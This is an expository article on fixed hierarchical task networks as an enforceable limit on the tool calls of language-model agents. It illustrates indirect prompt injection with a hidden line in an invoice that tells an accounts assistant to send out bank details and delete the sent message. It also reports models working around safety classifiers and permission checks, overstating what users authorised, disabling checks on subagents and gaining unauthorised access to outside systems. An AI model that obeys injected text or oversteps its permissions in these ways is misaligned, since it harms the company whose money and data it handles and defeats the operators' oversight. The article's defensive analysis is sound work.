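# Fixed hierarchical task networks as a limit on what language-model agents do

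## Background: task networks, tool-using agents and injected instructions

A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes a job as a set of tasks. A program can carry out some of these tasks directly. It must break the others into smaller tasks, following prewritten rules, until only executable actions remain. Researchers in automated planning have built software on this idea since the 1970s and applied it to manufacturing, military evacuations and the card game bridge.

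Large language models have given the idea a second use. Developers now build agents by connecting a model to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database or move money, and letting the model work through a job by calling them. Agents read web pages, messages and documents by strangers, some of whom write text meant to take over the agent. If a developer fixes in advance every way a job may break down into tool calls, it seems that no document can make the agent do anything else. The same restriction might also hold back a model that chooses badly on its own. Both hopes are reasonable, but they depend on who wrote the rules, what enforces them, and how much the rules leave for the model to fill in.

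### Tasks, methods and decomposition

The earliest HTN planners, NOAH (1975) and NONLIN (1977), were working programs without a formal theory. Erol, Hendler and Nau supplied precise definitions in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994). Their companion report, *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), gives a planning algorithm and a proof that it is sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns is correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

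They explained HTN planning by contrasting it with its predecessor, STRIPS-style planning. A STRIPS-style planner receives a goal, such as being in New York, and may return any sequence of actions that achieves it. An HTN planner receives tasks to perform, and may return only a sequence that it can derive by breaking those tasks down. For a traveller without a driving licence, a STRIPS-style planner might return a plan to take lessons, pass the test and then drive to New York. Whoever writes the HTN rules can exclude that plan, even though it would work, by allowing driving only for someone who already has a licence. For security, the interesting property of a task network is that it can exclude workable plans, since an attacker's plan usually works too.

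Primitive tasks are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the program executes them directly. Each one has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can run, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, write an action as a triple ⟨pre, eff⁺, eff⁻⟩ of sets of facts. A state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The action can run in s if pre ⊆ s, and running it produces the new state (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺, which is s with the facts that the action makes false removed and the facts that it makes true then added. Paying a bill might require the fact "supplier known", delete "bill outstanding" and add "bill paid".

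A compound task is one that the program cannot execute directly. It needs a method, a pre-written rule that replaces the task with a set of subtasks and their order. A compound task can have several methods, and its subtasks can also be compound. Erol and colleagues give the example of a trip from Washington to Las Vegas. The starting network has four tasks: go to Las Vegas, see a show, get rich and go home. Going to Las Vegas comes first and going home comes last, but the other two tasks can happen in either order unless the traveller adds a constraint, such as getting rich before seeing the show. Such a set is called partly ordered. Going to Las Vegas is compound, and one method for it is to rent a car and then drive. The planner puts these two subtasks in the place of "go to Las Vegas", so both must come before seeing the show and getting rich.

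Planning repeats that step. The planner picks a compound task and a method for it, replaces the task with the method's subtasks and carries over the constraints, until no compound tasks remain. It then looks for a plan, which is a complete ordering of the actions, with every variable filled in, that satisfies the constraints and in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. If no such ordering exists, the planner can go back and try a different method.

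Later planners made the procedure more practical. Nau, Cao and colleagues (1999) presented SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, which plans steps in the order they will be executed. The current state is therefore available at every point in planning, so SHOP can test a method's preconditions with arithmetic, logical inference or a call to an outside program. Its successor, SHOP2, no longer required a method's subtasks to follow one strict order, and it won an award at the 2002 International Planning Competition. Goldman and Kuter (2019) describe the next version, SHOP3.

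Hierarchical planning has many formal variants, and *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) stresses the need to distinguish them. The relevant variant for limiting behaviour is the strict one, in which a planner can add only actions that a method produces.

A fixed task network draws on a method library, the complete set of methods available to the agent, which cannot change while the agent is running. The HTN label now also covers agents with no fixed methods. The agent in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) represents its work as a task network in the sense of Erol and colleagues, but a language model writes the decompositions during the run, and the results of earlier subtasks shape the later ones. This makes the agent more flexible, but whatever can influence the model can also influence the network, so the network does little to limit what the agent does.

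### An accounts assistant

For example, an assistant that works for a company's accounts department might have eight tools: `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `request_approval`, `pay`, `send_mail` and `delete_mail`. Each tool call is a primitive task. One of the assistant's jobs is the compound task HandleInvoice, and the method library holds three methods for it.

| Method for HandleInvoice | Tool calls, in order |
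|---|---|
| A | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `pay` |
| B | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `request_approval`, `pay` |
| C | `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `send_mail` (a query to the supplier) |

Method A is for routine bills, method B is for bills that a manager should see first, and method C is for bills with a problem, such as a missing order number. The three rows of the table are the permitted sequences for this task, meaning the action sequences that the assistant can derive from HandleInvoice with this library. None of them contains `delete_mail`, so an assistant that follows the library cannot delete a message while handling an invoice, even though it has the tool for other jobs.

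A classical planner has a description of each action's effects before it starts, but a language-model agent can't have one for an action like `read_invoice`, because nobody can write down in advance what it will return. The assistant has to read the invoice to determine whether A, B or C is the right method, and the invoice comes from outside the company.

### The free-form loop and prompt injection

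Most agents have no method library. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes one of the most common designs, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), as a loop. The model writes a thought about what to do next and calls a tool. The tool's result goes into the model's input, and the model then writes its next thought.

Free-form tool use of this kind copes well with situations that no developer foresaw. If asked to deal with an invoice, the assistant might find that the supplier's name isn't in the records, search the mailbox, find a message about a change of name, look up the new name and pay. It can recover in this way because anything it reads can change what it does next, but this also exposes it to injected instructions.

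The invoice could also contain a line of white text on its white background, instructing the assistant to search the mailbox for bank details, send them to an outside address and delete the sent message. The assistant has a tool for each step. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the loop carries it out just as it carried out the search for the supplier's new name.

This is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent by placing instructions in data it reads. Security researchers call the invoice version indirect because the attacker never types anything into the agent, and anyone who can send the accounts department a bill can attempt it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that such an attacker only has to put content where the agent will come across it, such as a web page, email, document or database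 record, and needs no access to the channel between user and agent.

Prompt injection exploits the way language models take in text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as one sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers, with no hard boundary between them in the architecture. Developers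 can mark which part is data and train the model to give it less authority, but these measures only make injection less likely to succeed and don't create such a boundary.

David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The post recommends using deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. A fixed task network could be one such safeguard.

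*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* counts an attack as successful only when the model follows the injected instruction instead of the user's task, not whenever an injection is present. Success rates have changed quickly. The survey of threats and defenses cites rates above 60% across leading models on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and of 50–80% against production coding agents, but those figures predate the strongest current models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's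 on every injection test it includes.

So the argument for an outside limit can no longer depend on the model obeying any stray sentence, but it is still fairly strong. An attacker can keep sending invoices at almost no cost, and a single success may be a payment that the company never recovers. A test also contains only the attacks that its makers thought of or their testers found.

### Planning before reading

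A plan-first agent settles its steps before it reads any untrusted data. Willison's (2025) commentary *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an example from the paper of the same name by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The agent commits to two calls, first to read the calendar and then to write an email to John Doe's address. Text that an attacker has planted in a calendar entry can spoil the body of the email, but it cannot change the recipient or add a third call. The agent has settled its control flow (which actions run and in what order) and left part of its data flow open (which values pass between them). An HTN agent also makes its commitment before it reads, but its method library exists before any request arrives, whereas in most plan-first agents a model writes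 a new plan for each request.

### Three sources of unwanted action

Even when no outsider has injected an instruction, a model can make a misaligned choice, meaning one that goes against what the user or operator intended. For example, if a bill is due today and the manager has not answered the request for approval, the assistant might pay it anyway because paying completes the job.

Similar cases have occurred in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored use within the company, the model in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents (further copies that take on part of a job) with permission checks disabled. These events made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that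 the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes more serious events in testing. On three occasions, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

The assistant can also make plain errors, such as reading 1,450.00 as 145,000, confusing two suppliers with similar names, or supplying an invoice number that appears nowhere in the document. Error and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the log of tool calls may look the same whether a model mistakenly treats an action as permitted or deliberately overstates its permission.

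Developers already measure some of these things separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is less likely to act outside the boundaries it has been given and, separately, that it resists prompt injection better. Improving one does not guarantee improving the other, because a model that ignored every injected instruction could still skip the approval step on its own initiative.

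A monitor, a program outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call, can enforce a task network without knowing what caused a call. If it compares every call with the permitted sequences, it will stop `delete_mail` during HandleInvoice whether the call came from a hidden line of text, a misaligned model or an error. The cause matters for the calls that the monitor allows. An attacker looks for the permitted sequence that does the most harm, and tries again after a failure. A misaligned model could do the same from a better position, since it may know the whole method library and be the component that fills in the payment details. Errors are not chosen to do harm, so a network that excludes most wrong sequences will catch many of them, though it will not catch a misread figure in a payment that was due anyway.

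### What the limit has to specify

To say that a fixed network "limits" an agent means little until one has named the actions, the adversary and the assumptions.

The actions are sequences of tool calls. During HandleInvoice, the example network excludes deletions, mailbox searches and a second payment. It does not by itself exclude a payment to the wrong account, because `pay` is a legitimate step in methods A and B and the account number is a value passed to it. *AttriGuard* (2026) likewise points out that restricting an agent's tools achieves nothing when the attacker's task uses the same tools as the user's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask for more than a fixed order of steps. Their guiding principle is that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. Methods A and B both pay after reading the invoice. The invoice did not add the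 payment to the plan, but its contents may well determine the amount and, if the assistant uses them to choose between A and C, whether any payment is made.

An outside attacker can put any text into an invoice or a message, but cannot edit the method library, the developer's instructions or the user's request. The model is harder to describe as an adversary because it is inside the system. It may choose among A, B and C and supply the values for each call, and in some designs it will have helped write the methods.

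The limit depends on four assumptions about the system. The method library must stay unchanged during a run. Every tool call must pass through the monitor, with no other route to the bank or the mail server. Each primitive task should correspond to one tool call that does only what its name suggests; a `pay` tool that also accepted arbitrary banking commands would make the table of methods almost meaningless. If the agent can replan, which means changing the remaining steps after execution has begun, the new steps must come from the same library. If any of these assumptions fails, the permitted sequences still describe what the designer intended, but the agent can do more than they allow.

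No published study appears to have tested a classical HTN planner on a prompt-injection benchmark, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from security tests of plan-first agents and related systems, in which a model usually writes the plan that the agent must then follow.

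## The action sequences a fixed network allows

A starting task and a fixed method library determine which sequences of tool calls an agent may make. Anyone with a copy of the library can therefore work out this limit in advance, without testing the model or guessing what attackers will write. This requires exact definitions of a task network and a solution.

### Formal definitions

Geier and Bercher's *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011) reduced Erol and colleagues' formalism to a few essential parts, and later theorists have built on this version. Tang and Bercher recently stated it clearly.

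A task network is a triple ⟨T, ≺, α⟩. T is a finite set of identifiers, ≺ is a strict partial order that specifies which identifiers must come before others, and α gives each identifier a task name. The identifiers allow the same task to occur more than once. If the accounts assistant receives two invoices, T is {t₁, t₂}, and α gives both the name HandleInvoice. If the assistant must finish the first invoice before starting the second, then t₁ ≺ t₂. If the order doesn't matter, ≺ is empty.

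A method is a pair ⟨c, tn⟩, where c is the name of a compound task and tn is a network that may replace that task. Method A pairs HandleInvoice with the network `read_invoice` ≺ `look_up_supplier` ≺ `pay`.

Decomposition applies a method to one task t in a network ⟨T₁, ≺₁, α₁⟩, replacing t with a fresh copy ⟨T′, ≺′, α′⟩ of the method's network. The new set of identifiers is (T₁ \ {t}) ∪ T′. The new order keeps every pair in ≺₁ that did not involve t and adds every pair in ≺′. The inserted tasks also take t's position relative to the other tasks, as renting a car and driving did in the Las Vegas example. If t₁ ≺ t₂, applying method A to t₁ gives a four-task network of three tool calls followed by HandleInvoice for the second invoice.

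An HTN problem consists of the facts, actions and methods, an initial task network, an initial state and a goal, which is a possibly empty set of facts. A solution is a network of primitive tasks that the methods can produce from the initial network. At least one ordering of these tasks must respect ≺, be executable from the initial state and end in a state where the goal holds.

Geier and Bercher represent the derivation of a network as a decomposition tree, with the initial task at the root and the actions as leaves. A reviewer can therefore trace any action in a solution, such as a tool call, to the method that introduced it and back to the initial task.

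### Permitted sequences as a language

In formal language theory, a language is a set of sequences of symbols, and a grammar is a set of rules for producing them. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) notes that HTN planning closely resembles a grammar. Actions correspond to terminals, the symbols that appear in finished sequences; compound tasks correspond to non-terminals, the placeholders that the rules replace; and methods correspond to the rules.

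Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014) made the comparison exact in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* by defining the language of a planning problem as the set of all executable orderings of its solutions, or the set of permitted sequences.

The accounts assistant has eight tools, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences of three calls and 8⁴ = 4,096 of four calls, or 4,608 in all. A free-form agent could produce any of them, but the methods for HandleInvoice permit only three, or one in 1,536.

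That ratio makes the limit look stronger than it is, because most of the excluded sequences are of no use to anyone, and an attacker needs only one useful sequence that the library still allows. The library does exclude the white-text attack, because `look_up_supplier` is the only call that any method permits after `read_invoice`.

If the assistant handles n invoices in a fixed order, with three choices for each, it can follow 3ⁿ permitted sequences. Different sets of choices always produce different sequences, because every method begins with `read_invoice`, which marks the start of a new invoice. For ten invoices, there are 59,049 sequences of 30 to 40 calls each. Without methods, the assistant could call the eight tools in more than 10³⁶ sequences of those lengths.

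A designer who doesn't know how many invoices will arrive can write a recursive method, one that leads back to the task it decomposes. For example, ClearInbox might decompose into either nothing or HandleInvoice followed by ClearInbox. The library then permits infinitely many sequences, but the assistant has no more freedom in handling any single invoice than before.

### What kinds of rule a network can express

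Linguists and computer scientists sort languages into classes by how complicated their rules are. One way to tell the classes apart is by the memory a program needs to check whether a sequence belongs to the language. Each class in this table includes the ones above it.

| Class | Memory a checking program needs | Example from the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | A list of the sequences | One invoice, by method A, B or C |
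| Regular | A fixed amount, however long the sequence | Any number of invoices, one after another |
| Context-free | A fixed amount plus a stack, where the program can see only the top item | Some number of approval requests, then the same number of payments |
| Context-sensitive | An amount proportional to the length of the sequence | Two such batches in progress at once, with their steps mixed |

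Höller and colleagues worked out which class of formal languages each kind of network can generate. A network without recursion permits only finitely many action sequences. Their follow-up, *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (2016), adds that such networks generate exactly the finite languages. So for any finite list of acceptable sequences a designer writes, some non-recursive network permits those sequences and no others.

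If every method puts its subtasks in one strict order, the networks generate exactly the context-free languages. In the approvals example, suppose the compound task PayBatch has two methods. One is `request_approval`, then PayBatch, then `pay`, and the other is `request_approval`, then `pay`. Each use of the first, recursive method adds one request at the front and one payment at the back, so the number of payments always equals the number of requests. A monitor with a fixed amount of memory cannot enforce that rule for batches of every size, because it can only count up to a fixed limit.

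Partly ordered methods can produce sets of action sequences that no context-free grammar generates. Höller and colleagues proved this with a task that splits into two unordered subtasks. The first produces some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, and the second does the same with *c*s and *d*s. Neither subtask has to wait for the other, so their steps can interleave in any way. A grammar that only tries the two subtasks in both orders fails even in a much smaller case. If one subtask produces *ab* and the other *cd*, the grammar generates *abcd* and *cdab* but misses *acbd*.

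Even when task networks include partial order, recursion, preconditions and effects, the sets of action sequences they allow are all context-sensitive languages, but some context-sensitive languages are beyond them. For example, a context-sensitive grammar can generate exactly the sequences that repeat one action a prime number of times, but no task network can.

A language's class describes how complex its rule is but indicates little about how much the rule permits. For example, the set of all possible sequences of the eight tools excludes nothing, yet it is a regular language, one of the simplest kinds. Richer classes are useful to a designer because they allow tighter rules, such as matching payments to approvals, although checking them generally takes more computation.

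### What preconditions remove

Methods are only half of the definition of a solution, because the actions must also be able to run in the chosen order. Höller and colleagues separate the two by imagining each half without the other. If the designer deletes all preconditions and effects, what remains is the set of sequences that the methods produce. If the designer deletes the hierarchy instead, what remains is every sequence of actions that can run from the initial state. The permitted sequences are the intersection of these two sets:

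L(P) = L(methods alone) ∩ L(preconditions and effects alone)

Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice, so that the starting network contains two HandleInvoice tasks, one after the other. The methods produce 3² = 9 sequences. In four of them the assistant pays twice, because it uses method A or B both times. If `pay` requires the fact "bill outstanding" and deletes it, the second payment cannot run, which rules out those four sequences and leaves five. This works only if the program that tracks the facts matches both documents to the same bill.

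Under the formula, a new method can add permitted sequences but never remove any. A new precondition can only remove them, and a change to an effect can add or remove them. A security reviewer should therefore look most closely at new methods and changes to effects.

Preconditions alone would be a poor substitute for methods. Höller and colleagues show in their 2016 paper that if an ordinary planning action can run twice in a row, it can run any number of times in a row. The first run makes all the action's changes to the state, so the third run starts from the same state as the second. Ordinary preconditions can thus limit the assistant to a single payment, but a method can also limit it to exactly three identical payments in a row, by listing `pay` three times.

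Another example has three actions that may run in any order except one. Any set of ordinary preconditions and effects that permits the other five orders also permits the sixth, but a task network can exclude just that one. This might matter if an assistant leaks data when it reads a confidential file, then reads a stranger's message, then sends mail, but the same steps are harmless in most other orders. The result no longer holds if actions have conditional effects, meaning effects that depend on the state in which the action runs, because a planner without any hierarchy can then express every regular language.

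### Interleaving

So far the assistant has handled its invoices one at a time. If it uses method A for two invoices and must finish the first before starting the second, the network permits one sequence. If the starting network leaves the two tasks unordered, the six calls can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. This count treats reading the first invoice and reading the second as different actions. A log that recorded only tool names would show five distinct sequences. With all three methods available for both invoices, the network permits 9 sequences if the tasks are strictly ordered and 290 if they are unordered.

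None of the extra sequences contains a new kind of call, and each invoice still goes through the steps of its own method. However, the extra sequences change what the model has read by the time it acts. In 18 of the 20 interleavings, the assistant reads both invoices before it pays either. If the second invoice contains hostile text, that text is in the model's input when it fills in the details of the first payment. Under the strict order, the assistant completes the first payment before it opens the second invoice. The first invoice can still affect the second payment unless the designer also clears the model's input between invoices.

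*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine from Google that uses regular expressions, a standard notation for regular languages, to describe the sequences of tool calls a language-model agent may make. In that notation, the invoice methods would be `read_invoice`, then `look_up_supplier`, then one of `pay`, `request_approval` followed by `pay`, or `send_mail`. Sapien's "shuffle" operator lets two subtasks interleave while each keeps its own order. Like most plan-first agents, Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request.

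Partial order also complicates method preconditions, which many HTN planners use to determine when a method may be used. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, shows that planners interpret these preconditions in two ways. In the SHOP family, the condition must hold immediately before the method's first action. In HDDL, the input language of the International Planning Competition's HTN track, a planner may check the condition earlier, so unrelated actions can run between the check and the method's first action.

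In Oates's example, a robot has to ship an order and, independently, do maintenance that closes the loading bay for a while. The shipping method requires the bay to be open. Under the HDDL reading, the robot may check that the bay is open, close it for maintenance and then start shipping the order through the closed bay. A formal version of the example has five actions and 30 possible orderings, of which the HDDL reading allows all and the SHOP reading allows 19. The same file can permit different sequences depending on which planner reads it. The two readings agree when all the tasks have a strict order, because nothing unrelated can then come between the check and the first action.

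Oates also shows how to get the stricter reading in a planner that doesn't support method preconditions, by adding two facts, "free" and "lock". Checking a method's condition takes the lock, the method's first action releases it, and no unrelated action can run in between. Oates verified the central proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Even under the stricter reading, a method's condition has to hold only when the method starts. Suppose method A requires the supplier to be in good standing, and a separate task can withdraw that status. Method A begins with `read_invoice`, so the supplier could lose its good standing after the assistant reads the invoice but before it pays. A designer who wants to prevent that payment should attach the condition to `pay` itself.

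### When the limit is empty

A task network can satisfy every definition above and still exclude no sequence of actions. Tang and Bercher use such a network in a proof about the difficulty of planning, following an idea from Erol and colleagues. It has a single compound task, C, and one method that replaces C with nothing. For each action *a*, another method replaces C with *a* followed by C.

With the assistant's eight tools, this library has nine methods. To produce the attack from the white text, the planner replaces C with `search_mail` and C, then replaces each new C in turn with `send_mail` and C, `delete_mail` and C, and finally nothing. The same procedure produces any other sequence of calls, of any length. The network is therefore a free-form tool loop written in HTN notation, in which the agent makes any call and then decides again. In the intersection formula, the methods permit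 every sequence, so only the preconditions exclude any.

A limit therefore comes from what the particular methods leave out. Arranging an agent's work in a hierarchy contributes nothing by itself, and neither does fixing the library, since these nine methods can stay fixed forever. (A planner that may insert actions that no method produced loses much of the limit in a similar way.)

Few developers would write such a catch-all as their whole library. They are more likely to use one for a subtask whose cases they can't all anticipate. Suppose the accounts department adds a method D for confusing bills, which consists of `read_invoice`, then Investigate, then `pay`, and Investigate can become any series of calls to any of the eight tools. Even if the assistant makes exactly three calls while investigating, method D permits 512 sequences, including the white-text attack.

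The designer can fix this without listing every possible investigation, by limiting Investigate to `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `look_up_supplier`. The step can still call these tools in any order and as many times as it needs. There are now 27 possible sequences of three calls, and none of them sends or deletes anything. To judge a network with an open-ended step, a reviewer can ask which tools the step can use and what someone could do by calling them in any order, any number of times.

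Some requests push designers towards a catch-all rule. Tiffany and colleagues discuss the instruction to do whatever is on a to-do list at a certain web address. The agent must first fetch the page, and nobody can say which tool calls should follow until they have seen it. To allow every legitimate way of completing the request, a policy written with ordinary regular expressions would have to permit any tool call after the fetch. Sapien instead leaves a hole in the policy and has a model fill it once the agent has the list. An agent with a fixed method library has no equivalent, so it can take on only the items that match its existing compound tasks and must refuse the rest or hand them to a person.

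### Argument values

The counts above leave out the values passed to each tool, but formal HTN planning can represent them. *HDDL* (2019), the paper that introduced the competition language, defines solutions on grounded tasks, in which particular objects replace all the variables. Paying one supplier is then a different action from paying another.

Networks can also restrict the values. The formalism of Erol and colleagues includes constraints requiring two variables to be equal, or one variable to equal a given constant. If the company has 200 suppliers and method A leaves the supplier open in both `look_up_supplier` and `pay`, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations, and in nearly all of them the assistant looks up one supplier and pays another. The designer can reduce these to 200 by adding a one-line constraint that the two must match.

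A fixed network doesn't determine which of the 200 suppliers the assistant should pay, or how much. Erol and colleagues assume a finite set of constants, known when planning starts, but an invoice can contain any amount, and the agent learns it only by reading the document. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor for tool-using agents that handles this by separating rules about the order of calls from limits on their arguments. The monitor expresses the order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before or after what, and the limits as logical constraints, which can cover an unbounded range of values.

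Sapien's policies also combine the order of calls with checks on their arguments, and any argument that a policy doesn't mention is unconstrained. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to pay an invoice from a company called Acme. Their policy fixes the order of calls so that the agent can't pay before it has read the list of invoices, fixes the recipient so that it can't pay a different company, and checks the amount against the data the agent has read so that it can't invent one. A task network that specified only the order of tools would prevent the early payment, but it would still let the agent pay the wrong company or invent an amount.

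### Harm within the permitted sequences

Tiffany and colleagues also measured how much harm a set of permitted sequences still allows. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal, rather than planting injections and counting how often a model obeyed them. This is also the right test for a fixed network, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

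The experiments compared Sapien with an allowlist, which permits certain tools for the whole task, with any arguments and in any order. They used two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, which were combined with attackers' goals to make 949 cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, for which 212 attacks were written, aimed at the tools and data that each task needs.

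| Attacks that the policy rules out | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, across four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attackers' goals require a tool that the user's task never uses. It does much worse on Toolathlon, where the attacks use the same tools as the task. Sapien's advantage comes from checking both the order of calls and their arguments, so a network that fixed only the order would probably do worse than Sapien, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two checks.

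Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to exclude, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning, which a deterministic check cannot judge. Usually the agent made a permitted call and the harm was in what it wrote, such as a false statement in a file or message. In one Toolathlon attack, the agent compiles interview feedback and writes the expected file at the expected step, but the attack changes a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation.

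The accounts assistant has the same weakness. Method C sends a query to the supplier, but the sequence does not prevent that query from including another customer's bank details. Method A pays a fraudulent invoice if the supplier is in the records.

An agent can also do harm by stopping. A monitor that checks calls one at a time has to allow every beginning of a permitted sequence, because the remaining calls may still follow. If text persuades the assistant to give up after `look_up_supplier`, the bill goes unpaid even though the assistant has made no forbidden call. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this kind of failure from what Sapien is meant to prevent, along with leaks through the agent's choice among permitted paths. An attacker who sends invoices can exploit such a leak slowly, learning something about what the assistant found in the company's records each time it pays, sends a query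 or does not reply.

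## Who writes the methods and connects them to tools

Somebody has to write the methods and specify which real tool each primitive task calls before the first invoice arrives. Because the monitor enforces the method library, mistakes included, an error in the methods or the tool assignments changes what the assistant is allowed to do on every later run.

### The parts of a library

*HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) describes a working system that keeps these parts in separate layers. The system plans with GTPyhop, a Python planner in the SHOP family, and reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets servers offer tools to language-model agents. One MCP server can't call a tool on another, so a program on the agent's side has to coordinate any job that needs several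 servers.

The planning layer contains the actions with their preconditions and effects, the methods, and the starting states and tasks. The planner doesn't contact any server. For any value it doesn't have yet, it uses a placeholder, such as "account number of this supplier", so it can still check preconditions and the order of steps.

The binding layer connects each action to exactly one tool on one server. It also has extractors, which specify where to find a value in a tool's output, and templates, which specify where a later call should use that value. The execution layer works through the plan, saves each extracted value and substitutes it wherever a template refers to it. The bindings for method A of the accounts assistant might be as follows.

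| Action | Values passed to the tool | Values saved from its output |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | the new document | `supplier_name`, `invoice_total` |
| `look_up_supplier` | `${context.supplier_name}` | `supplier_account`, from the first search result |
| `pay` | `${context.supplier_account}`, `${context.invoice_total}` | none |

These bindings determine where the money goes. If the author saves the account number printed on the invoice and uses it in the last row, the assistant will pay any account the sender chooses, even though it makes its calls in the same order.

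Taking the first search result is also risky. An extractor in the demonstration by Jacopin and colleagues does this with a disease database, where a wrong first hit would probably waste some research. In an accounts department, if a fraudster registered a supplier under a similar name, that supplier might become the first hit. The researchers had to write their extractors by hand because none of the servers declared its output format. If a server changed that format, an extractor could pick up the wrong value.

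The demonstration used eight third-party servers with a total of 140 tools for looking up diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. The library defined ten actions, so no plan made from it could include the other 130 tools. Three runs of one stored plan produced the same eight calls in the same order.

A domain expert can inspect such a plan before it runs, but sees placeholders instead of values. Some plans are also too long to read closely. In a second domain, a simulated laboratory that prepares DNA samples for copying, plans ranged from 55 actions for four samples to 611 for 96 samples. A reviewer would do better to study the methods and bindings that produce the plans.

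### Three possible authors

A human expert can write the library, a model can write it offline for a person to review, or a model can write a new plan for each request.

| Author | What stays fixed during a run | When the author finishes | Who has approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The whole library | Before deployment | The expert and any colleague who reviews it |
| Model working offline | The whole library | Before deployment | The human reviewer |
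| Model planning each request | One plan or policy | After the request arrives, before the agent reads outside data | Often nobody, unless the user checks the plan |

Experts know the procedures, but writing them down as methods is slow. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, note that hierarchical models are also harder to validate, debug and maintain than ordinary planning models. People who write methods also leave out actions. Lutalo and Bercher use a language model to repair such methods, guided by a plan that the repaired library must accept. For a security library, somebody should first decide whether to allow that plan, because the repair changes the limit on what the agent can do.

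A method library that a model writes offline is as fixed as one written by an expert, if nobody changes it after approval. Its trustworthiness depends on how well the reviewer finds mistakes in files they didn't write.

Writing a plan for each request has one security advantage. A library has to cover every kind of invoice the department handles, while a plan for one routine bill can leave out the approval and query steps altogether. But the plan comes from a model each time, so the same request can produce different plans. Jacopin and colleagues make this objection to ReWOO and LLMCompiler, two systems in which a model commits to a plan in advance. An expert can review a library once and rely on that review for thousands of invoices, whereas a new plan needs a new review. (Some HTN agents also add methods during a run, such as the extended version of ChatHTN that Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025),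 in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, describe, and their libraries are therefore not fixed.)

### Generating a library from tool servers

In *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jacopin and Takahashi present htn-creator, a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a language model) that lets a model write HTN domains offline. It takes a collection of MCP servers and produces the actions, methods, starting states and bindings.

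A model that writes all of this from a single prompt tends to confuse the plan's structure with the movement of data through it. The templates are especially troublesome because their meaning when the plan runs differs from how they look in the Python code. The skill therefore has the model work in three passes, for structure, data flow and binding. A validation step checks the output of each pass before the next begins.

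The researchers ran six configurations three times each on one laboratory-robot domain. The configurations differed in the version of the skill, the model (Claude Sonnet or the smaller Claude Haiku), and whether the model had the skill. With the second version, both models reached a 100% pass rate for output quality, compared with about 48% without the skill. Haiku followed the three passes less consistently than Sonnet, with a standard deviation of 24% compared with Sonnet's 3.5%.

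This is good evidence that splitting up the work helps, but the sample is small. The 100% figure comes from three runs with each model, and six runs without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level.

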